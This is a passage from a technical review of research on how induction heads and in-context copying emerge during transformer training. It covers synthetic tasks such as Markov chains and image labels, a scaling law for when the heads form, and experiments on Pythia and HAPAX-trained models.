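- **Local dependency:** whether the next token depends on the current one at all. Without it, there are no global bigrams beyond the overall token frequencies.
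- **Categories:** whether the vocabulary has groups of tokens with similar successors, as nouns or verbs do.
- **Token frequencies:** uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian.

These would give twelve combinations, but a table without local dependency has identical rows, so it can't have separate categories. That leaves nine. Judged by the prefix-matching score, induction heads formed in the following cases:

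| Transition table | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3 | Frequency 0.9, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| local dependency, categories, Zipfian | no | yes | yes |
| the other five with local dependency | no | no | yes |
| the three without local dependency | no | no | no |

The token frequencies and categories mattered only near the boundary. With very little repetition, no table produced an induction head, and with a lot of repetition, all six tables with local dependency did.

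The result in the last row depends on how one identifies an induction head. Aoyama and colleagues also measured logit attribution, which is how far a head's output directly raises the logit of the correct token, and how well the whole model predicted the repeated token. On these measures, some models without local dependency behaved as though they had induction heads when repetition was high. They must have used the context somehow, but no head attended strongly to the expected position. The researchers don't know why, and suggest that the models may have found another mechanism. The result in the top row is more robust, because on every measure only the Zipfian table with categories produced heads at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

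Local dependency is also confounded with predictability. Aoyama and colleagues aimed for an entropy of about 6.2 bits in every table, equivalent to a choice among roughly 75 equally likely tokens, and came close in the six tables with local dependency. In the tables without local dependency, the token frequencies determine the entropy, which ranged from 9.5 to 13.3 bits. The failure to form an ordinary induction head could therefore be due to the lack of bigrams or to the much higher entropy.

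Results on other tasks suggest that induction heads don't always need global bigrams to form. Singh and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues trained models on data in which no item had a fixed successor, and the models still formed induction heads. But those models had to answer only one question, at the end of each sequence, and the answer was always in the context.

### Agreement between the tasks

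Repetition within a sequence has the most consistent effect. It promotes copying in the image task, in Reddy's simplified version of that task and in generated text. Bietti and colleagues' models also learned to copy more slowly when fewer of their training tokens were repeated outputs. The evidence that varied outputs encourage copying comes from the trigger task, which tested how well a model copied unfamiliar outputs, and from the images with several possible labels, which tested whether a model copied at all.

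Aoyama and colleagues relate their result on Zipfian frequencies to that of Chan and colleagues, but the two studies found different benefits. In Chan and colleagues' image task, a more skewed distribution reduced in-context learning, but it let the model memorise common classes without losing the ability to copy. In Aoyama and colleagues' artificial languages, the Zipfian distribution helped induction heads to form, but only in combination with categories and a borderline amount of repetition. No other task has confirmed that effect or the numerical boundary between frequency and reliability.

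## Other synthetic tasks, including some where memorisation comes last

In the trigger task, transformers store the global bigrams quickly and form the induction head later, but this order does not hold in every task. When every sequence has its own statistics, a model has no global statistics to store, yet it still learns in stages. When a model can either memorise the answers or copy them from the context, it often copies first and memorises later.

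### A new Markov chain for every sequence

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each sequence from its own Markov chain, a process in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token. Each chain has its own bigram table, which the model has to infer from the sequence. They drew each row of the table at random, with all possible rows equally likely. Most chains had two or three different tokens, and each sequence was 100 tokens long. The transformers had two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and vectors of length 16.

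Suppose the tokens are a, b and c, and the sequence so far is *a b c a c b a b c a*. Three strategies give different predictions for the next token.

| Strategy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform guess | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| in-context token counts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| in-context bigrams | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Token counts favour a, which makes up four of the ten tokens. But b came after two of the three earlier a's, and c came after the other. The best estimate of the probability that j follows i is

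$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times j has followed i, $N_i$ is the number of times any token has followed i, and k is the number of different tokens. For b after a, this gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 3) = 0.5. The added 1 comes from the assumption that all rows are equally likely, and it keeps unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero.

The models learned the strategies in the order of the table. Their loss fell quickly to the level expected from using token counts, hardly changed for a long time, then fell quickly to nearly the best possible level. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the second drop came at different times. One-layer models never reached the second drop. When the next token depended on the two tokens before it, models with three heads per layer went through a further stage, in which they used token triples.

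By the end of training, the models had formed a previous-token head and what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. Different tokens may have followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so the statistical induction head has to estimate probabilities from several of them.

The token-count stage has a counterpart in the trigger task, where $W_O^2$ learns to copy while attention is still nearly uniform. A head in that state also outputs roughly the in-context token counts. These counts help little with the trigger task, but for random Markov chains they are a useful prediction alone.

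### The long token-count stage

To explain the plateau, Edelman and colleagues analysed a smaller model with two sets of trained weights. The weight $v_j$ determines how strongly the first layer looks back j − 1 places, and the matrix W determines how well the current token matches the token found there. After p tokens, the score for token i is

$$\sum_{t\le p,\;x_t=i}\;\sum_{j=1}^{t}v_j\,W(x_p,\,x_{t-j+1})$$

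If only $v_2$ is nonzero and W is the identity matrix, the score counts how often i came after the current token. If only $v_1$ is nonzero and every entry of W is 1, the score counts how often i occurred.

For chains with two tokens and a uniform starting point, the first gradient step strengthens the diagonal of W about four times as much as the other entries, so matching begins to develop at once. But the gradient on $v_j$ is roughly proportional to (T − j + 1)(T − j + 2), where T is the sequence length. For T = 100, the gradient is about 2% larger for the current position than for the previous one. While W is still nearly uniform, this bias pushes the model towards token counts. The previous position gets the largest weight only after the second step, when matching has started to work.

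This agrees with the freezing experiments on the trigger task, in which the second attention matrix could begin to learn before the first. But it doesn't fully explain the plateau, because the smaller model spent little time, if any, at the token-count stage, while the transformers stayed there for a long time. Edelman and colleagues also found less clear evidence in transformers that the second layer learns first.

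A strange side effect of training gives the analysis some support. In a two-token chain that repeats its current token with probability a, tokens m places apart have a correlation of $\lambda^m$, where λ = 2a − 1. Once W has begun to match tokens, the gradient for looking back m places is proportional to the average of $\lambda^{m+1}$ over the training chains. This average is positive for odd m but zero for even m, because λ is negative as often as positive. The first layer should therefore start looking back three and five places as well as one, although only the previous token is useful. Edelman and colleagues also found this pattern in transformers, shortly before the second drop in the loss.

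To test whether the simpler strategy delays the better one, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which both tokens are equally common in the long run, so token counts don't help predict the next token. These models learned in-context bigrams much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains.

That is better evidence than a single training run could give, but the change also made the current token more informative. The mean squared difference between the two rows' probabilities for a given token is 1/6 in the original two-token chains and about 1/3 in the altered ones. A stronger bigram signal could account for some of the faster learning. Edelman and colleagues claim only that the token-count solution may cause a delay. Since both strategies read the context, the result does not show that global bigrams would also cause one.

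### A finite set of chains

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data. Their models never see the same chain often enough to memorise it. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) instead drew between 4 and 2,048 chains in advance and generated every training sequence from one of them. They trained a two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers on sequences of 512 tokens, using a vocabulary of ten tokens.

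Even a model that has memorised all the chains can't predict from the current token alone, because each chain has a different row for that token. It has to infer from the sequence which chain generated it. Park and colleagues describe four algorithms, which differ in what they read from the context and whether they use memorised chains.

| Algorithm | Information from the context | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
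| unigram retrieval | token counts | average of the memorised chains, weighted by how well each fits |
| bigram retrieval | pairs of successive tokens | average of the memorised chains, weighted by how well each fits |
| unigram inference | token counts | each token in proportion to its count |
| bigram inference | pairs of successive tokens | the add-one formula above |

Bigram retrieval has the lower loss on the training chains because it only has to identify which of the 64 chains produced the sequence, while bigram inference has to estimate every row from scratch. By a rough calculation, if the true chain and a wrong one are both random, each observed pair gives on average 0.9 nats of evidence for the true one. Singling out one of 64 chains takes about ln 64 = 4.2 nats, so five to ten pairs are usually enough. After 400 tokens, bigram inference has about 40 successors of each token to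 estimate from, and its expected loss is still about 9/(2 × 40) = 0.11 nats above the minimum.

Retrieval does badly on a new chain, and a longer context makes it worse. As the context grows, retrieval settles on the memorised chain that fits best, but Park and colleagues show that when chains have ten possible tokens, even the nearest memorised chain is usually further from the new one than the average of all the chains is.

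They used two tests to identify the model's algorithm. Shuffling the context preserves token counts but breaks up adjacent pairs, so it harms only predictions that rely on those pairs. To detect retrieval, they gave the model a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains.

Models trained on few chains used retrieval, and models trained on many used inference. Models trained on an intermediate number began with retrieval, switched to inference and then slowly returned to retrieval. With 128 chains, an induction head formed after about 600 steps and improved predictions on both training chains and new ones. Afterwards, predictions on the training chains kept improving while those on new chains got worse. Park and colleagues saw this return to retrieval mainly with 32 to 1,024 chains.

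They also fitted the model's predicted probabilities as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. With 64 chains, the largest weight moved from unigram inference to bigram inference, and after about 1,000 steps it began to move to bigram retrieval. Weights fitted only on training chains predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

Park and colleagues looked for the memorised tables in the last feed-forward layer, because a good fit to the outputs doesn't prove that the network contains four separate mechanisms. They could reconstruct rows of the training chains from that layer's neurons after the model had returned to retrieval, but not while it was using inference. They call this evidence preliminary.

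The order also depended on the design. With learned position vectors instead of rotary ones, which encode relative distance, both bigram algorithms appeared long after unigram retrieval. With only two tokens, a chain has two free probabilities instead of 90. In that setting, bigram inference almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains. When each token also encoded the transition that led to it, the unigram retrieval stage disappeared, because the model no longer needed attention to find pairs.

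### Copying that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar reversal in the image task of Chan and colleagues. All the training sequences were bursty and came from 1,600 classes, so copying and memorising both gave the right answer. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas the earlier experiments had ended after 500,000.

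In-context accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy from the weights alone slowly increased. A developer watching only the training loss would have missed the decline. Copying was enough to solve the training task, so the task did not require the model to lose this ability.

With more classes, in-context accuracy peaked higher and declined more slowly, as expected if more classes take longer to memorise. Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. Moderate L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, appeared to stop the decline. It also helped when Singh and colleagues applied it only to the feed-forward layers or only to the image network, but not when they applied it only to attention. This suggests memorisation outside the attention layers was displacing the copying.

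Models with longer vectors also kept their in-context learning for longer. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorisation and copying compete for space in the residual stream. When they trained models on data that allowed only one of these strategies, longer vectors consistently helped memorisation but not copying. If longer vectors do not improve copying by themselves, reduced competition is a plausible reason why copying lasts longer in models that have them.

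When Park and colleagues trained all their models for 10,000 steps, larger ones seemed better at inferring new chains. The advantage reversed when they gave every model the same amount of computation, which meant fewer steps for larger models. In that comparison, a model four times as wide as the standard one needed 1,024 training chains before bigram inference appeared, 16 times as many as the standard model needed. Park and colleagues attribute this to faster memorisation in wider models.

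Singh and colleagues conjecture that a model abandons copying, even though it already works, because softmax attention never puts all its weight on the matching example, which leaves a small loss that memorisation can remove. They left the idea for later work.

### Shared parts in the two strategies

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the reversal in a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. They used 12,800 classes with fixed labels. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a query image from one of the two classes.

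Their most direct test swaps labels. Suppose class X had the label 24 during training and class Y had 25. The test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then presents X again for the model to label. Copying from the sequence gives 25, while recalling the training label gives 24. The model mostly copied at first. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and by the end the model almost always gave the memorised label.

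Yet the model still depended on the context. Accuracy was barely above chance when the correct label was absent from the sequence, and 98.7% when it was present but next to the wrong image. The model used its weights to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. This strategy suits the task because the right label is always one of the two, and choosing between them is much easier than choosing among 12,800.

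Both strategies use second-layer heads that attend to a label and copy it to the output. They differ in what the first layer provides:

- While the model copies from context, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, so the second layer can find the label whose image matches the query.
- Once the model relies on memory, first-layer heads at the label positions attend to the labels themselves. The second layer finds the label that the weights associate with the query, whichever image stands before it.

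To test this account, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different points in one training run. They put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the model, which still showed the same shift from copying to memory. They then fixed the first layer as it was at a given point, and the balance between the strategies stopped changing after that point. These results locate the switch in the first layer.

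When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so that only copying could work, the model stayed on a long plateau. It learned to copy much faster on data where it could also memorise the labels. The shared second layer explains this difference, since giving the model a trained second layer from the ordinary run removed the delay on the reshuffled data.

That second layer came from a model that had once copied from context, which might explain why it helped. Singh and colleagues therefore took second layers from a model whose training data ruled out copying. These layers still allowed a new model to learn to copy, but only if they were taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. The second layer apparently has to learn to find and copy labels, but becomes useless for in-context copying if it specialises too much in memorised pairs.

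Memorisation can also prevent copying. Singh and colleagues took the model that could only memorise and continued its training on data that allowed both strategies. An early version of the model copied temporarily, but a version in which memorisation was fully established never copied.

They condensed these interactions into a toy model. With single numbers instead of vectors, its loss is

$$L=\bigl[(1-abc)^2+0.1\bigr](1-dbc)^2+0.1\,a^2d^2$$

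where b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer's role in copying and d for its role in memorisation. If copying is perfect and d = 0, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero only if dbc = 1 and a = 0. The final term penalises using a and d together. In the simulation, d is a vector with 160 entries and the others have 20 each, so memorisation is slower to learn. Copying appears first and later disappears.

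Singh and colleagues chose the constants and lengths that make memorisation slower but ultimately better, so the simulation shows that these assumptions are sufficient but doesn't show that they are true of transformers. In the toy model, the faster strategy should remain if copying is as good as memorisation, meaning the 0.1 in the first bracket is zero. This suggested a new experiment, in which Singh and colleagues made copying more accurate by using the same drawing for the query and its example in the context. In-context learning then persisted in both the two-layer transformer and a 12-layer one.

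### Predicting the order from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a theory of when models change strategy and test it on three kinds of task. In the simplest, each training sequence consists of draws from one of D urns, each with its own mixture of balls. A memorising predictor stores the mixtures of all D urns and infers which urn the draws come from. A generalising predictor estimates the mixture from the draws alone, so it also works for a new urn.

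In all three tasks, the transformer's predictions were usually close to those of one of these two predictors. Models memorised the urns when trained on few of them and generalised when trained on many. For intermediate D, the models began closer to the generalising predictor and later moved towards the memorising one.

The theory treats training as a Bayesian comparison of the two predictors. The simpler one has the higher prior probability, and the one with the lower loss gains support as training continues. In a simplified version, the log odds in favour of the memorising predictor after n sequences are

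$$\ln\frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{generalise})}\approx n\,\Delta-C$$

where Δ is its advantage in loss per sequence and C its extra complexity. The model switches at n = C/Δ. More urns increase C, because there is more to store. They also reduce Δ, because a large collection of urns resembles the distribution they came from. If doubling D doubles C and reduces Δ by a tenth, the switch comes about 2.2 times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise report that the time before memorisation takes over grows faster than in proportion to D.

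Wurgaft and colleagues' full model adds assumptions about how quickly transformers learn and has three free parameters. It predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly without access to their weights, including under conditions they had not used to fit the parameters. This is strong evidence that loss and complexity determine much of the order of learning in these tasks.

The results with reshuffled labels in the 2025 image experiments are harder to explain with this theory. When memorisation is impossible, copying has no competing strategy, so a simple comparison of loss and complexity gives no reason for it to emerge more slowly. The parts that the two strategies share do explain the delay. One could define a strategy's complexity relative to what the network has already learned, but that would require knowing which parts are shared, and the theory was meant to work without looking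 at the weights.

Park and colleagues also argue that it may be impossible to make claims about in-context learning that hold in every setting, because small changes in the set-up alter which algorithm dominates. Aoyama and colleagues object to the Markov-chain mixture because it changes the whole distribution of tokens from one training sequence to another, which they consider unlikely in the batches used to train a language model.

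### Why the order differs between tasks

| Task | Learned earlier | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| trigger task | global bigrams | copying by an induction head |
| new Markov chain for each sequence | in-context token counts | in-context bigrams |
| intermediate number of fixed chains | inferring the chain from context | retrieving memorised chains |
| image classes with fixed labels | copying from context | labels stored in the weights |

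Much of the difference comes from how many things there are to memorise and how often each one occurs. In the trigger task, each character occurs about 2,000 times per training step on average. In the two-layer image task, a batch has 32 queries and there are 12,800 classes, so each class is the query once every 400 steps on average. Copying and memory began to coexist after about 3 million sequences, when each class had been the query roughly 230 times. Memory had taken over by about 20 million sequences, or 1,600 queries per class.

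An induction head doesn't need to store an answer for each class, and training on any sequence can improve the same matching and copying. Adding classes or chains therefore favours copying over memorisation, as long as memorisation is possible.

How a model accesses the stored information also matters. It needs only the current token to use a global bigram. It must identify a memorised chain from a series of tokens before it can use it, and it must recognise a class in varied drawings before it can use the memorised label.

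These tasks also differ in architecture, optimiser and loss, so comparisons between them are only suggestive. The experiments that changed the number of chains or classes within a single task are better evidence, and they suggest the same conclusion. Park and colleagues' models never went through a lasting inference stage when there were few chains, just as Chan and colleagues' models did not learn to copy when there were too few image classes.

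Whether a model keeps its earlier strategy depends on whether the later one does the same job. Memorising labels and copying them are two ways to answer the same query, so once a model has learned one, there is much less training pressure to keep the other. In the trigger task, the model needs global bigrams after some characters and copying after others, so copying remains useful however long training lasts.

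## Evidence from language models trained on text

Ordinary text has no labels that separate global bigrams from in-context ones, so researchers can't measure the two abilities in a language model as cleanly as in the trigger task. They rely on checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), ablations (which disable part of a trained model), and occasionally changes to the training loss.

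### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Every model with more than one layer had a short bump in its loss curve early in training. During this bump, induction heads formed and the models gained most of their in-context learning ability.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning on text in general, not on particular tasks. Its score is the average loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 50th. If a model's average loss is 3.4 nats at the 50th token and 3.0 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, meaning that loss is 0.4 nats lower with the additional context. The choice of these two positions was somewhat arbitrary, but the paper reports that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

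Induction heads and better in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues looked for further evidence. When they altered the keys to make induction heads easier to form, the timing of the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. In small models, disabling the heads after training removed much of the in-context learning. They also found heads that both copied literal sequences and responded to more abstract patterns. This supports their broader hypothesis that large models match tokens approximately, so that an earlier pair A B also makes a token similar to B more likely after a token similar to A.

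"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but its causal evidence covers only small models and is weaker for those with feed-forward layers. For large models, the paper relies mainly on induction heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improves, and on how smoothly the measurements change with model size. The timing leaves room for other explanations, because previous-token heads form then too, and a model can use information about the previous token for purposes other than copying.

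### Bigrams come before copying

Before a language model copies reliably, its predictions resemble simple counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n successive tokens. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024) reports that a model first approximates how common each word is, then how likely each word is to follow the current one, and later takes longer sequences into account. *Language Model Behavioral Phases Are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports the same progression in models of different designs and sizes.

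The order matches the trigger task, but a model's predictions don't reveal where it stores the bigrams. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen found that trained models contain small sets of weights that can predict the next token from the current one alone. Bigram predictions therefore remain in the weights after the model has learned better ways to predict.

None of this shows that learning bigrams early slows the formation of induction heads. To test that, an experimenter would have to weaken the global bigrams in the training text, keep the repetition within passages the same, and see whether the heads form sooner.

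In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti compared a generic prediction with one that depends on the context in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many public checkpoints. They tested the models on 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the expected next word is "Mary".

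Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, predicted "the" from about step 10 to step 1,000. The probability of the correct name began to rise after step 500, and after about 2,000 steps the model preferred it to both "the" and the other name. The generic answer came first, as it did in the noisy version of the trigger task.

However, the sentences don't isolate the bigram "to the". "The" is so common in English that a model that had learned only word frequencies would also predict it. An ordinary induction head wouldn't produce "Mary", because the earlier "to" in the sentence comes before "a", and the head would copy "a". Finding the name takes a circuit of several attention heads. The experiment is evidence that generic predictions precede contextual ones, but it doesn't directly test global bigrams against induction heads.

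### Removing generic predictions from Pythia

Chen, Bruna and Bietti also tested whether the feed-forward layers are responsible for the generic word. Following a method by Sharma and colleagues (2023), they kept only the strongest components of some feed-forward matrices. These are the next-word probabilities in Pythia-1B after "Madrid is located in", before and after this truncation:

| Next word | Full model | Truncated model |
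|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The full model continues with "the north of Spain", and the model with truncated feed-forward weights continues with "Spain". In the sentences about Mary and John, truncation raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 at step 14,000. The weaker components of the feed-forward weights evidently contribute a lot to predictions of generic words, and removing them makes other predictions relatively more likely.

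The model must recall "Spain" from its weights because the word doesn't appear in the prompt. Chen, Bruna and Bietti acknowledge that such a fact could count as a stored association, but they classify the task as reasoning because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". The Madrid example therefore contrasts a simple association with a more complex one and involves no copying. Predicting "the" is also not an error, since "in the" can begin a correct answer. The full model already outputs "Spain" when the prompt is "Madrid is located in the country of".

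Results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic problems, were mixed. The prompts contained between one and eight worked examples.

| Model | One example, full | One example, truncated | Eight examples, full | Eight examples, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% | 66.1% | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% | 73.6% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

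Truncation also raised all three models' accuracy with two examples in the prompt and lowered it with four. If the removed components only interfered with reasoning, removing them should not lower accuracy with four examples. They probably also hold something useful that a model needs in some settings.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Earlier studies reported widely different points in training at which induction heads emerge. According to Aoyama and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found that they emerged after 1 to 3 billion training tokens, while Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found a range of 64 million to 2 billion. Much of this variation depends on how many tokens a model processes per weight update.

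Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and approximated its curve with three straight segments: an initial flat stretch, a steep rise and a plateau. The emergence point is where the first segment meets the second. Across 35 models, it was close to

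$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where U is the number of updates, B the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence (the context length). With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives about 574,000/(2.79 × 73.5), or 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so the heads should begin to form after about 46 million tokens. Pythia's settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, give about 390 updates and 820 million tokens.

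Both exponents are below 1, so larger updates have diminishing returns. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed to reach the emergence point by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. It therefore matters whether a study reports the emergence point in updates or in tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the set-ups with additional random seeds. Their averages are evidently base-10 logarithms, which the last column below converts to ordinary numbers. The predictions come from the formula.

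| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The law captures the overall trend, but individual predictions can be wrong by more than a third. It also does not capture how the gains from larger batches level off. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 reduced the observed number of updates by only 16%, while the law predicts 40%. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to these six set-ups alone, the batch-size exponent was about 0.47 instead of 0.37.

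The reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed emergence points makes the fit look better than it is. Both quantities are measured in tokens, which are the number of updates multiplied by B and C, so they would correlate to some extent even if the formula gave every model the same number of updates. In a stricter test, which used the law to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

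Model size had no detectable effect on the emergence point. For a model ten times as large, the confidence interval ranges from about 26% fewer updates to 33% more, but either effect would be small compared with those of batch size and context length. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their models with the same learning rate, so the law doesn't account for how learning rate affects the emergence point.

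The law's fitted constants also depend on whether emergence is measured by the prefix-matching score or by the whole model's accuracy in completing repeated random sequences. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the law predicts that accuracy will start to improve at about 9,200 updates, over three times as late as the rise in the prefix-matching score. A head can attend to the right token long before the model ranks that token first. Under Pythia's settings, the two predictions are much closer, at about 390 and 450 updates.

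Forming induction heads earlier doesn't necessarily produce a better model. With a context length of 1,024, every increase in batch size made the emergence point earlier, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. Every model trained on a billion tokens, so larger batches meant fewer updates. At a batch size of 512, training took only about 1,900 updates, and the heads began to form more than 40% of the way through.

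### Repetition and the growth of the heads

A longer context also contains more repetition. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, lengthening the passages from 64 to 1,024 tokens raises the average frequency of repeated tokens from 0.17 to 0.46 and their average reliability from 0.07 to 0.14.

Aoyama and colleagues selected passages to vary repetition alone. This changed how fast the strongest induction head's score rose, but did not significantly change when the rise began. Changing the batch size shifted the start of the rise without consistently changing its speed. Longer contexts changed both the start and the speed. They conclude that the number of tokens per update determines when induction heads start to form, and that repetition determines how quickly the heads strengthen.

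The evidence that repetition speeds up the rise is stronger than the evidence that it leaves the start unchanged. Repetition had a correlation of 0.93 with the speed of the rise and −0.64 with the emergence point. The second correlation suggests that more repetition may make the rise start earlier, but with so few models it could easily be due to chance.

In very short contexts, a head can score well by chance because it has few tokens to attend to. In a sequence of four tokens, random attention gives the right one a weight of about 0.25. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention to find out how high a score could be by chance. They concluded that models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, and that those with 32 tokens formed very weak ones at most.

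### Do longer contexts help or hinder?

The law predicts that an induction head forms in fewer updates when contexts are longer. However, Muşat and colleagues proved that the formation time grows with the square of the number of pairs in the sequence, and Zucchet and colleagues measured longer plateaus when their recall task had more pairs.

Aoyama and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a longer context gives a language model more tokens per update and more repeated bigrams, but also more distractors among which it has to find the right token. The recall tasks isolate the effect of the distractors, while the other two effects seem to dominate in text, at least up to some length.

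The number of predictions the model learns from in each sequence supports this. In the recall tasks, the model learns from only one answer per sequence, however long the sequence is, whereas a language model learns from 16 times as many predictions in a passage of 1,024 tokens as in a passage of 64.

The conflict is also smaller if one counts tokens instead of updates. At a batch size of 16, the model with a context of 64 began to form induction heads after about 21 million tokens, and the model with a context of 1,024 after about 53 million. The model with the longer context needed fewer updates, but each update covered far more text.

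If the benefits level off while distractors keep accumulating, very long contexts should eventually also increase the number of updates needed for induction heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of this reversal in runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, but they stress that they don't know whether it is systematic or whether harder retrieval causes it. The repeated runs at a batch size of 16 are consistent with this explanation, since doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by only 11%. The law is therefore least reliable for long contexts, which current language models use.

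### Few-shot learning without much copying

In-context learning often means few-shot learning, in which a model solves a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues distinguished this from the general fall in loss over a long text, which they mostly studied. Later work has questioned whether induction heads explain both.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) separates extractive tasks, whose answer is in the input, from abstractive tasks, whose answer the model has to produce itself. For example, picking the first of three listed words is extractive, while completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo" is abstractive because the model can't copy the answer from the input.

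Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output makes the model perform the task shown in the examples. According to Şahin and colleagues' summary, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance, but heads with high prefix-matching scores seemed to turn into other kinds of head later in training. Induction heads could therefore be a necessary stage in training even if the finished model relies on other heads.

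Crosbie and Shutova's ablations of induction heads greatly reduced performance on pattern-recognition tasks, which indicates that a trained model uses these heads for those tasks. The ablations also leave open whether every few-shot ability has to develop from such heads.

Şahin and colleagues tested the developmental claim by changing the training loss. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on any token that completes a bigram already seen in the passage. In the sequence *a b c a b*, the final *b* doesn't count towards the loss because *a b* has occurred before, but the second *a* does. The model still receives the whole passage as input, but correctly copying a repeated bigram doesn't reduce the loss.

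Two models with a billion parameters each were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens of text, using Pythia's settings. One used the ordinary loss, and the other used HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, in relative terms. A control model that excluded the same number of tokens, chosen at random, still reached 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The drop in copying therefore came from which tokens HAPAX excluded, rather than how many.

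Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore ran a second test that excluded such examples. They also compared a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Model size | Examples | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
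| 1 billion | may contain the answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion | never contain the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion | may contain the answer | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion | never contain the answer | 18.4% | 30.3% |

The abstractive abilities clearly survived. HAPAX also did better when the examples never contained the answer, but this is weaker evidence, because the method both removes the reward for copying and trains the model to avoid earlier continuations. When a token recurs and the next token still counts towards the loss, that next token always differs from the ones that followed before. Avoiding earlier continuations is an advantage in a test where earlier answers are always wrong.

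Sentiment classification shows how large this effect may be. The smaller ordinary model scored 64.6% when the right label could appear among the examples and 2.7% when it couldn't. The HAPAX model scored 17.4% and 36.8% in the same two conditions. Both models seem to respond strongly to the labels in the prompt, but in opposite directions. However, the HAPAX model also did better at naming a country's capital, at 42% against 30%, which takes more than avoiding earlier answers.

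These accuracies are low in absolute terms. Translation into English averaged 4.3% for the smaller ordinary model and 6.1% for HAPAX. The experiment covers abilities that appear in fairly small models, and abilities that need larger models may develop differently.

### Which ability the abrupt change reflects

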